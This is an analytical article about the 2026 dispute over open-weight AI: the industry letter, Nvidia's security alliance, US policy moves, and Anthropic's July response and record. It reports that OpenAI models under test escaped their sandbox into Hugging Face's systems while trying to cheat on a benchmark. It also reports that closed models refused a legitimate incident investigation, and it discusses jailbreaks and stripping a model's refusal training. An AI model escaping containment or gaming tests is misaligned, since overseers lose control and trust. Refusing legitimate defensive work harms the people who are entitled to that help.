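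Microsoft kept adding signatories to the letter without changing its date, so press reports give very different totals. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 on 24 July, the day it was published, which matches the first version. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) soon reported 32, and *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported 50. PPC Land describes a letter published on 24 July with 77 signatories.

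| Date | Signatories | Notable names |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face |
| 24–25 July | 32 | OpenAI, Cisco and GitHub join |
| 26 July | 50 | Google, AMD and Cloudflare have joined; Amazon has not |
| Around 27 July | 77 | SpaceX has joined |
| By 28 July | No exact count | Amazon has joined |
| 2 August | 235 | |
| 3 August | More than 270 | |

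OpenAI changed its position and signed within about a day. 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* reports that before OpenAI signed, its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed Huang's post and said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on the Thursday that more models and more use were good. These remarks fit with signing the letter but do not explain why OpenAI waited. The company made little of its signing, as the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* indicates.

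Google and Amazon do not seem to have given public reasons either. IT之家, citing Forbes, reported speculation that Amazon had delayed signing to protect its investment in Anthropic, but State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) listed Amazon among the signatories on 28 July.

SpaceX signed over the first weekend, but the list includes neither xAI nor SpaceXAI, and reports differ on whether Elon Musk's AI lab signed. In substance it did, because by July the makers of the Grok models belonged to SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February. In May, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026), Musk wrote that xAI would be dissolved and that SpaceXAI would be the name for SpaceX's AI products. Musk also said he fully supported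 the letter.

Anthropic was then the only leading American lab missing. Sacks exaggerated when he wrote that "the entire tech industry (save for Anthropic)" had come out for open source. Apple, Oracle, Salesforce and the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab are also absent from Microsoft's August list. Their absence attracted much less comment, probably because none of them competes with open models as directly as Anthropic does.

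### What the signatories stand to gain

Nvidia has the most obvious interest. It sells chips to companies that train and run models, so each additional model creates demand for its products, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia would also depend less on a few giant customers if thousands of companies ran their own models.

Microsoft's position is more complicated because it is one of OpenAI's biggest backers. Paul Roetzer, who runs the research firm SmarterX, began his discussion of the letter by asking why such a company would promote open models. A likely answer is that Microsoft also rents out computing power and sells business software, so it can run an open model for its customers without paying a lab for each request. Open models also give it more bargaining power over OpenAI.

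Several of the first 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI and Reflection, build open models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that save money when capable models are cheap. DoorDash, which signed later, uses Chinese open-weight models and was one of three companies that House investigators examined in detail.

OpenAI and Google had more to lose by signing, because limits on cheap foreign rivals would have helped sales of their closed models. Google's open-weight Gemma models have had more than 300 million downloads, but SmarterX estimates that Google waits 12 to 18 months before it opens up once-frontier technology. Open models that old take few sales from its newest models. Signing also didn't commit either company to publish anything, and refusing would have exposed them to the criticism Anthropic received.

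Nearly everyone in this dispute took the side that suited their business. OpenAI and Google are partial exceptions, though their support would be stronger evidence for the letter's claims if it had hurt their business more. The claims about access and customer control hold up regardless of who makes them, but the security claims need other evidence, since companies that sell chips and cloud services have no special knowledge of whether attackers or defenders benefit more from open weights.

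### The Open Secure AI Alliance

After the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. Its members build and share open tools for securing software and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reported 37 members at the launch. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120, including Amazon, which joined that day.

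The alliance's founding example was a recent break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on their own machines and used it to examine more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* presents this as proof that defenders need open models. The incident does show that a closed model's safeguards can fail a legitimate user in an emergency. A closed lab could fix that problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does through Glasswing, but a company under attack may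 not have time to apply.

Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers. Most of the alliance's work is more technical. Nvidia contributed a research framework for testing and tracing what agents do, and Mistral released the weights of a safety classifier. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a plan for companies to report AI incidents and near misses in confidence so that others could learn from them. SpaceXAI, a founding member, said it planned to publish the weights of its Grok models.

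Anthropic did not join, but its refusal to sign the letter is better evidence of its views. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the letter, and they are not on Nvidia's expanded list of partners either. Anthropic also does not avoid joint security work in general. In 2024 it was a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI, a similar industry group that included Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024).

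### What Washington did afterwards

By early December 2026 the federal government had not restricted the publication or use of American or Chinese open-weight models. Its first major decision after the letter matched what the signatories wanted. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing new models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models.

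Under the framework, developers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities submit them for testing voluntarily. Open models could still come under review later if their abilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The signatories had asked only for no premature restrictions, so exempting open models even from voluntary tests gave them more than they had requested. The White House never published the framework. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) which models it covered.

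It is hard to say how much the letter influenced this, since Sacks and Kratsios had both defended open models before the framework appeared. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The framework was also poorly suited to dealing with Chinese labs, which had no reason to seek Washington's approval. Officials kept other options open, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over large-scale covert distillation.

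Putting a company on the Entity List might achieve less than either side assumed. Zhipu is on the list, yet Hugging Face could still run Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and the alliance then cited the result as a success for American cyber defence.

In the autumn the government mostly encouraged American alternatives and tightened controls on hardware. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, which controls computing power but not published weights, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence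 Technology* (2026). Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule was issued, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The strongest call for restrictions came on 20 November from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models in their place. Part of their evidence appears to be Anthropic's September analysis of GLM-5.3, although they do not name the developer. They also say that companies can adapt, rename and pass on a downloaded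 model until nobody knows where it came from. The July letter's signatories had conceded much the same, but concluded that prohibition was the wrong response. Garbarino and Moolenaar want Washington to act before Chinese models become as hard to remove as Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

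## Anthropic's answer of 27 July

### Three days without a reply

Anthropic took three days to respond to the July letter and did not answer Business Insider's request for comment. At 14:44 on Monday 27 July, The Next Web complained that the company had not explained how its objections to the June order fitted with its refusal to sign the letter. Amodei's post appeared the same day. The Next Web's follow-up, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), called the post a response to its earlier report but wrongly dated the post to Sunday.

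Anthropic's post, *Our position on open-weights models*, does not answer that complaint or mention Fable 5 or the June order. In it, Amodei replies to a different accusation, that Anthropic wanted open-weight models banned to protect its business.

Anthropic had been quiet about the letter, but on 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that it and OpenAI were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* described a joint lobbying effort ahead of the White House's testing framework. The two labs wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and they were also warning about Chinese open models. OpenAI then signed the letter anyway, so a company could evidently lobby this way and still sign.

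### Why Amodei opposes a ban on using Chinese models

Amodei begins with reports that officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He then considers whether a ban would reduce either of the two dangers that worry him most.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not slow such a government down. He writes that the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry, in which case nobody in the United States could download it.

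This reasoning holds for Chinese models, but Amodei goes further and says that whether a model has open weights is irrelevant to this danger. That is less convincing for American models, because if an American lab published the weights of the world's best model, the Chinese army could download them too. Amodei does not discuss this case, although it would be an argument for restricting American open weights, which the July letter's signatories most wanted to protect.

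The second danger is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. Amodei thinks openness does matter here, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. PPC Land notes that he supports this with a footnote citing the UK AI Security Institute. But he argues that a ban on American business use would not reduce the risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

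That answers the concern about misuse well, but the concern about alignment less well. "Nothing" is too strong, because a law-abiding company that lets a badly aligned model write its software is exposed to the model's faults, and a ban on using the model would remove that exposure.

Both of Amodei's arguments are also about a ban on *using* models. A ban on *publishing* dangerous weights would be a different policy, and it could reduce the second danger when the developer is subject to American law. Amodei rejects a blanket ban on open weights, but he gives no argument against stopping the release of a particular dangerous model, and his own testing proposal could stop such a release.

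Amodei also acknowledges that a ban would shield American labs from competition, but says this "has never been my goal". His case against the ban doesn't depend on his motives, which nobody outside the company can check.

### Chips, distillation and testing

In place of a ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes three measures. The first is to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. He relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself, so he argues it cannot overtake the United States without American ones. He considers this measure the most direct way to block the first danger. He also expects it to help with the second, because it would hold back labs that American law cannot reach.

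The second measure is action against industrial-scale distillation. Training a model on Claude's answers takes much less computing power than training one from scratch, so distillation partly defeats the chip controls. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Anthropic bans the accounts it catches. In another footnote that PPC Land summarises, Amodei admits that the company can often identify them only after much of the distillation has happened, and that the operators use large numbers of fake accounts. He therefore wants the government to deter distillation, though he does not say how.

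The third measure is mandatory testing, before release, of every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks. It would apply to open and closed models alike, and Amodei speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He wants tests to settle whether open models really are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. One method he considers promising is modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio. (Anthropic edited the post on 28 July to make clear that the research was a collaboration.)

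Amodei was optimistic in describing mandatory testing as close to a consensus. The July letter's signatories had not asked for it, and the White House framework of 4 August left testing voluntary.

He also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China, too, has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. Without such an agreement, the proposal has a gap. If Moonshot published an untested model, Washington could forbid American companies to use it, but Amodei says that kind of ban would not stop attackers. If Washington did nothing, the testing duty would fall on American developers while their Chinese competitors ignored it. Amodei does not say which he would prefer.

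### What Amodei accepts and rejects in the letter

Amodei agrees with much of the July letter. He accepts that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also endorses the signatories' proposal to deal with distillation through targeted legal and commercial rules, which he says is what he has in mind too. But Amodei is mainly worried about theft through distillation, whereas the signatories were mainly worried that officials would treat ordinary distillation as theft, so they may agree partly in wording only.

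He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to AI capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. A defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

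The word "necessarily" makes these claims easier to reject. The signatories wrote more cautiously that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and Amodei could accept that and still want dangerous models tested. But the signatories do use the supposed advantage to defenders as a reason against prohibition. Their argument is mostly about cybersecurity, so his biological example is a fair challenge to that supposed advantage.

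Amodei gives no other reason for not signing the letter. He disagrees with its reasoning on safety but does not object to any of its three requests. OpenAI and Google may have had similar doubts and signed anyway.

### Anthropic's record on open weights since 2023

Readers can check the post's central claim, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", against the company's statements to governments and the public.

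In June 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, was asking how to hold AI developers accountable. In its submission, Anthropic (2023) asked the government to require external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, before advanced AI could be released. A month later Amodei testified to the Senate. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, he said that the scaling of open-source models was going down "a very dangerous path" and that after an uncontrolled release a model is "entirely out of your hands". He was clearly hostile to publishing ever larger models, but in these remarks he warned against it without proposing a ban.

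The fullest early statement is Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). The company wrote that the vast majority of AI systems, "perhaps even all of them", were safe to publish then, but it expected this to change if models became capable of serious harm. A closed developer that discovered a dangerous misuse could add classifiers or check customers' identities, while anyone publishing the weights of an equally capable model would have to train it to resist the misuse and find a way to stop users from undoing that training. Anthropic called these requirements "inherently very costly" but necessary. It also said that it was "not an impartial actor", because it mainly sold proprietary systems, and that legitimate third parties should develop the tests.

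In July 2025 Anthropic asked for less, proposing a law that would only require the largest developers to be open about how they manage risks. The company argued that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be especially counterproductive because methods of evaluating models go out of date within months (Axios, 2025).

On the *Big Technology Podcast* of 30 July 2025, Amodei called open source "a red herring", a remark that can easily mislead out of context. Fortune (2025) reported it on 1 August as part of his quarrel with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The transcript, The Singju Post's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), shows that the interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, had asked about business, specifically whether customers might replace Claude with a free model once open models became good enough. Amodei answered that he cared only whether a rival model was better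 than Anthropic's at the tasks that mattered. He added that open weights lack much of the usual benefit of open source, and that somebody still has to pay to run the model.

The remark is therefore poor evidence of what he thinks about safety or regulation, but it does show that his view of competition has shifted a little. In 2025 he said it "doesn't matter either way" whether a rival is open, while in 2026 he accepted that open weights strengthen competition for some uses. He also cited the cost of running a model in 2025 to deny that open models are free, and in 2026 described it as the only cost of a public good.

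Amodei says he set out both of the post's dangers six months earlier in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates its publication to 26 January 2026. The essay's abstract supports him, describing five risks to civilisation, including models with aims of their own, small groups using AI to make biological and cyber weapons, and states using it to impose totalitarian rule. He already wanted strict export controls on chips at the time. His concerns therefore predate his awkward position in July.

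By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much stronger regulation than it had wanted a year earlier. On 10 June, two days before the order against Fable 5, Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a proposed framework for regulating AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing and a legal power to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that summer. According to Axios, the version Anthropic supported required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

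Anthropic did not add to its position in the days after Amodei's post. When Axios asked for comment for a 29 July article, the company pointed to the post. Anthropic's September analysis of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 gave a concrete example of his second concern.

The sentence about never advocating a ban is accurate on this record, since Anthropic did not propose in any of these statements to prohibit open-weight models as a category. Amodei's claim that he and Anthropic have "consistently advocated" all three measures is more doubtful. In 2023 Anthropic asked for compulsory testing, in 2024 it expected compulsory testing to become law eventually, in 2025 it preferred transparency rules, and in 2026 it returned to compulsory testing. The company could reasonably say that it changed its position because the models had become more dangerous, but Amodei says he has been consistent.

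### Whether mandatory testing would work as a ban

Several critics thought the denial did not address the real issue. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the blogger Xe Iaso (2026) argued that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is the same as advocating a ban. Iaso drafted the reply in late July and posted it in September.

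Amodei does not explain in the July post what happens to a model that fails testing, which determines whether testing amounts to a ban. In the more specific framework that accompanied his June essay, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers assess their models for catastrophic risks and regularly bring in an independent evaluator. A government agency could act if either assessment found that a model, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account".

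Those words would greatly affect open models, which the framework never mentions. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and either model could help an amateur make a biological weapon if it had no safeguards. One company sells access through an API. Its classifiers, records and power to close accounts all count as active safeguards, so its model may pass. The other company wants to publish the weights. Its model is protected only by its training to refuse, which users can undo with further training. An evaluator who took that into account would have to fail the second model, even though both companies faced the same test.

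The proposed penalties have the same effect. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further covered models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, require it to restrict access to a model already in use. A closed lab can comply with all of these, but a developer that has published weights cannot restrict access to the copies, and it may never be able to correct the problem if that means removing the danger. Read literally, the framework could bar such a developer from releasing another covered model indefinitely, so a cautious company would not publish weights.

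Anthropic's main protection against this result is a high threshold. The framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the computing threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. According to PPC Land, the revenue threshold in Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal was $100 million, so the company raised it fivefold as it made the duties heavier.

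The threshold would exempt nearly every university and startup, and the great majority of open models. But it depends on the company's size as well as the model's power, which does not match Amodei's demand that "all sufficiently capable models" undergo testing. A small lab with an efficient training method could publish a dangerous model without being covered. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. That would close the gap but also bring more open developers under the rules.

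The framework contains other limits on the government. The agency could not act on its own opinion of a model's risk, and one option would make it go to court for every penalty. Another would require it to hold models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". These options would protect an open developer from an arbitrary or hostile official, but would not help much against an honest finding that nobody can keep safeguards on a downloaded model.

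Anthropic wrote in 2024 that developers could publish weights with more confidence if they could make a model very hard to retrain for harmful purposes, and Amodei expressed the same hope in his remarks on modular training. An open model could pass the test if such methods work. Otherwise, the rule would prohibit open weights above a certain level of danger, and more open models would reach that level each year as the technology improved.

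Iaso's objection therefore holds for the most capable models but not for open weights in general. Anthropic could reply that testing is meant to stop dangerous releases, and in 2024 it compared its proposal to the safety rules for medicines and aircraft. Those rules do not ban medicines in general, but they do ban a manufacturer from selling a product that cannot pass. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

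Anthropic had acknowledged the first of those problems in its 2024 post, where it wrote that some of its ideas about open models were prone to regulatory capture, in which a powerful company bends the rules to its own advantage. To guard against this, it proposed that independent bodies define the dangers and run the tests. The 2026 framework gives independent evaluators a large role, but Anthropic drafted the standard they would apply, and that standard gives credit for safeguards that only a closed developer can currently maintain.

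## Whether Anthropic's June and July positions conflict

### The charge of inconsistency

The fullest version of the charge appeared in The Next Web on 27 July, the day Amodei published his answer. Its premises are roughly these:

1. In June the government restricted one capable model, and Anthropic objected that other models could already do what had alarmed officials.
2. When an ability is available elsewhere, restricting one source does not remove it. Attackers use another source, while people who follow the rules, including those who defend computer systems, lose a tool.
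3. The signatories of the July letter make the same argument about open-weight models.
4. A company that uses an argument to protect its own product should accept it when it protects other people's.

Anthropic should therefore have signed the letter, or at least explained why its argument no longer applied six weeks later. The Next Web also quoted the security leaders who had defended Anthropic in June, who wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". The Next Web thought that changing three words would turn their sentence into the case against banning Chinese models. The comparison became more awkward when Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, the model Zhipu had launched the day after the shutdown, to investigate a break-in at the company after closed models refused to help.

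### Checking the premises

The account of June is accurate but leaves out that Anthropic described only the abilities in Amazon's report as widely available, not everything the model could do. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. According to Anthropic's 12 June statement, its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". In June, therefore, Anthropic was defending the model together with its safeguards. It could not have made the same defence of a Fable 5 whose weights anyone could download, because most of those safeguards would have remained on Anthropic's servers.

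Anthropic accepts that restrictions can fall mainly on people who obey them. Amodei used this reasoning in July to oppose banning American companies from using Chinese models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Officials were reportedly considering that ban then, and Anthropic's June argument, its July argument and the letter all count against it.

The complaint that restrictions hurt defenders came mostly from Anthropic's allies. The company's 12 June statement mentions defenders once, to say that they use such abilities every day. The Next Web exaggerated when it wrote that Anthropic "spent June insisting restrictions punish defenders rather than adversaries", attributing the security leaders' argument to the company. The exaggeration is small, because Anthropic had benefited from that argument and referred to defenders again on 30 June.

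The comparison with the July letter is looser. Microsoft and the other signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, but they do not argue that a particular ability is already available from named competitors, which was the main point of Anthropic's defence. They were writing about a whole category of models and had no finding to dispute. The closest they come to Anthropic's argument is a warning that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They also claim that openness may itself make AI safer, and nothing Anthropic said in June commits it to that view.

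The last premise, that a company should apply its arguments to others as well as itself, is fair if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. The Next Web anticipated the likely objection that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, which is different from publishing one that anyone can copy and modify forever. It called this answer "coherent" but complained that Anthropic had not given it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave most of it in a post that same day. He wrote that developers can hardly apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them, but he did not connect any of this to the June order.

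The Next Web also attributed to him the stronger view that frontier models should stay with a few accountable labs. He does not say this in the July post, where he asks for tests that an open-weight model could in principle pass.

### The texts side by side

| Issue | Anthropic in June | The signatories, 24 July | Amodei, 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability available elsewhere | Other models, including GPT-5.5, can find the same flaws | Premature restrictions may drive innovation overseas | Banning business use would not stop attackers |
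| Defenders | They use these abilities every day | They need models comparable to attackers' | Broad access may help attackers more, for example in biology |
| Precedent | Recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases | Early restrictions would stifle competition | Testing should decide how risky open models are |
| Control after release | Monitoring, 30-day data retention, new safeguards, withdrawal | The developer loses control | Guardrails and monitoring are very difficult, withdrawal impossible |
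| Government power | It may block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process | It should not prohibit open weights | It should require tests of all sufficiently capable models |

All three texts object to officials acting before they have good evidence. Anthropic wanted "technical facts" before a recall, the signatories wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms, and Amodei wanted tests instead of assumptions. Precedent was also a concern in both months. Stamos told Axios in June that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Open-weight developers had reason to fear a similar precedent, since a government willing to act on one report about Fable 5 might act just as quickly on a report about their models.

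The texts come closest to contradicting each other on whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic explained why it did not want to block all searches for software flaws, citing the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Later that month Amodei wrote that broad access to AI abilities was at least as likely to favour attackers. He gave biology as his example, but he did not limit the claim to biology, and he was answering a passage about cybersecurity.

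The two positions conflict less on a closer reading. The earlier post was about finding flaws and reporting them responsibly, and in it Anthropic said Fable 5 should still refuse to find very complex flaws that no other widely available model can identify. Anthropic also meant to keep blocking exploit development until it could better restrict such work to people it trusted. So Anthropic seems to think that ordinary bug-hunting favours defenders but the most advanced hacking may not. That view is reasonable, but Amodei didn't explain it when he rejected the signatories' claim.

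### Control and the power to block

The clearest difference between the two months is what the developer can do after release. In June Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, but it thought release was safe enough because it could watch for successful attacks and stop them. To do this it kept customers' data for 30 days, at what it called a real cost to its business. Keeping the data may have been less essential than it sounded. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was introducing safeguards for business customers that it said could protect their data as effectively as keeping none of it, while still letting it police misuse. But Anthropic still could not police a copy running on someone else's machine.

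Control of this kind also has drawbacks, which support the signatories' case. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" when it limited the model's use for AI research without telling them. A customer who had downloaded the weights would not have faced that problem. The programmer antirez, replying to Amodei, argued that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks and that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier lab while staff are testing a new model. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems fits this prediction. The escape is a good reason to regulate what labs do internally, but it doesn't make a published model easier to recall.

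In an essay on 10 June, before the order against Fable 5, Amodei called for an agency that could block or pull models posing unacceptable risks, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's objection in June was therefore to the government's evidence and procedure. Because it had not opposed restricting capable models in general, it had no such principle to abandon in July.

The draft bill Anthropic was offering lawmakers in October shows what it had in mind. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block only models that might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Lutnick's letter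 would have failed under these rules, since he issued it without a judge's approval and Amazon's finding fell far short of that level of harm. The same rules would let a judge stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights, though a ruling a day after publication would be much less effective.

### The same flaw in an open-weight model

Suppose that on 9 June an American company had published the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5 and trained to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose also that two days later Amazon's researchers had found that, when asked to read some code and fix the flaws, the model listed vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that exploited one of them.

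With an open-weight model, Amazon could still report its technique to the developer and the government, but keeping it secret would help less. Amazon kept the technique private while Anthropic worked on a fix, which made sense because the fix would reach every user at once. An open-weight developer could publish a corrected version, but anyone who wanted to use the technique could keep the old one.

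The government could then order the developer to stop distributing the model. In one respect, its legal case would be stronger than the one it had against Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it needs a licence. The essay mainly questions whether answering a foreigner's question exports the model at all, because the user never sees its weights or source code. An open release gives foreigners the weights themselves, which probably does count as releasing the technology. But the export rules also exempt software that has already spread widely, and that exemption would fit published weights better than it fitted Fable 5. The government's case would therefore be strongest before publication and might be very weak afterwards.

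In June users lost access within five hours of Lutnick's letter. With an open-weights model, the developer could take down its own files and close its own service. The government could also press companies that host the model to remove it, which might be quite effective if the model were very large. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days of its launch, before other organisations could host the model. Few individuals could run a model of that size at home. If the main American hosts removed it, most ordinary American users would probably lose it, at least for a time. Foreign hosts could continue to run it, as could any organisation with its own copy and enough hardware. If Amodei is right about bad actors, the people officials feared most would probably be among those who still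 had it.

Next, investigators would want to know whether anyone had already misused the technique. Anthropic could search up to 30 days of records, though Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The open-weight developer would have records only from its own service. Some hosts might keep logs of their customers' requests, but nobody would have a record of what people did on their own machines.

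The developer could still build the main technical remedy, a new classifier, and publish it for hosts and businesses to install, and they might welcome it. But Anthropic's classifier worked because every request to Fable 5 had to pass through it. An attacker running a downloaded model would leave out the classifier, along with any step that sends blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Opus 4.8. The attacker could also train the model to stop refusing. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that anybody can retrain such a model "to hack all day long".

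Government testers could examine the corrected model just as CAISI examined Fable 5's new safeguards. The open-weight developer would also have an advantage in outside testing. In June Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, and after Friday night independent researchers could not try the technique on Fable 5 because the model was offline. With open weights and a published report, hundreds of specialists could have tried it over the weekend and compared the results with other models. That might have resolved the argument about severity much sooner. This illustrates the signatories' claim that openness lets more people examine a model, although the extra testing would not have helped anyone fix the copies already in use.

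In the last step in June, access returned gradually, first to Mythos 5 for an approved group and later to Fable 5 for everyone. The open-weight developer could restore access gradually only on its own service.

Most of the June remedy is therefore no longer available once the weights are public. But it may hardly have mattered for this flaw. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could find the same bugs and write the same exploit, attackers would have gained almost nothing from the flaw, whether the model was open or closed. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives such a finding the lowest grade, although an assessor could raise the grade for a downloaded model, where almost no jailbreak can be fixed quickly.

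The larger danger in the example is that the developer has published a model with abilities like those of Mythos 5, and someone can remove its training to refuse without using Amazon's technique. This danger would have been much smaller if the model had been something like Kimi K2.7.

The events of June also show a weakness in Amodei's July proposal to settle these questions through testing before release. Fable 5 had gone through long pre-release testing, and Amazon still found a new technique in launch week. The developer of a closed model can recover from a flaw that testers miss. For a capable open-weight model, testers would have to be confident that nobody will find a serious flaw later, which is much harder to establish.

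### When an equal model is already available

The difference in control does not fully answer the charge that the two positions conflict. Anthropic said that Kimi K2.7, whose weights were already public, was among the models that could match Amazon's results. If attackers could use Kimi, taking Fable 5 away from defenders made little sense.

The same reasoning applies to open releases. If an American company wanted to publish a model no better than Kimi K3 at anything dangerous, stopping the release would protect hardly anyone, because attackers can already download Kimi K3. It would also leave American users with one fewer model to choose from. Anthropic's severity scale is consistent with this, because each capable open-weight release lowers the score of jailbreaks that provide similar capabilities.

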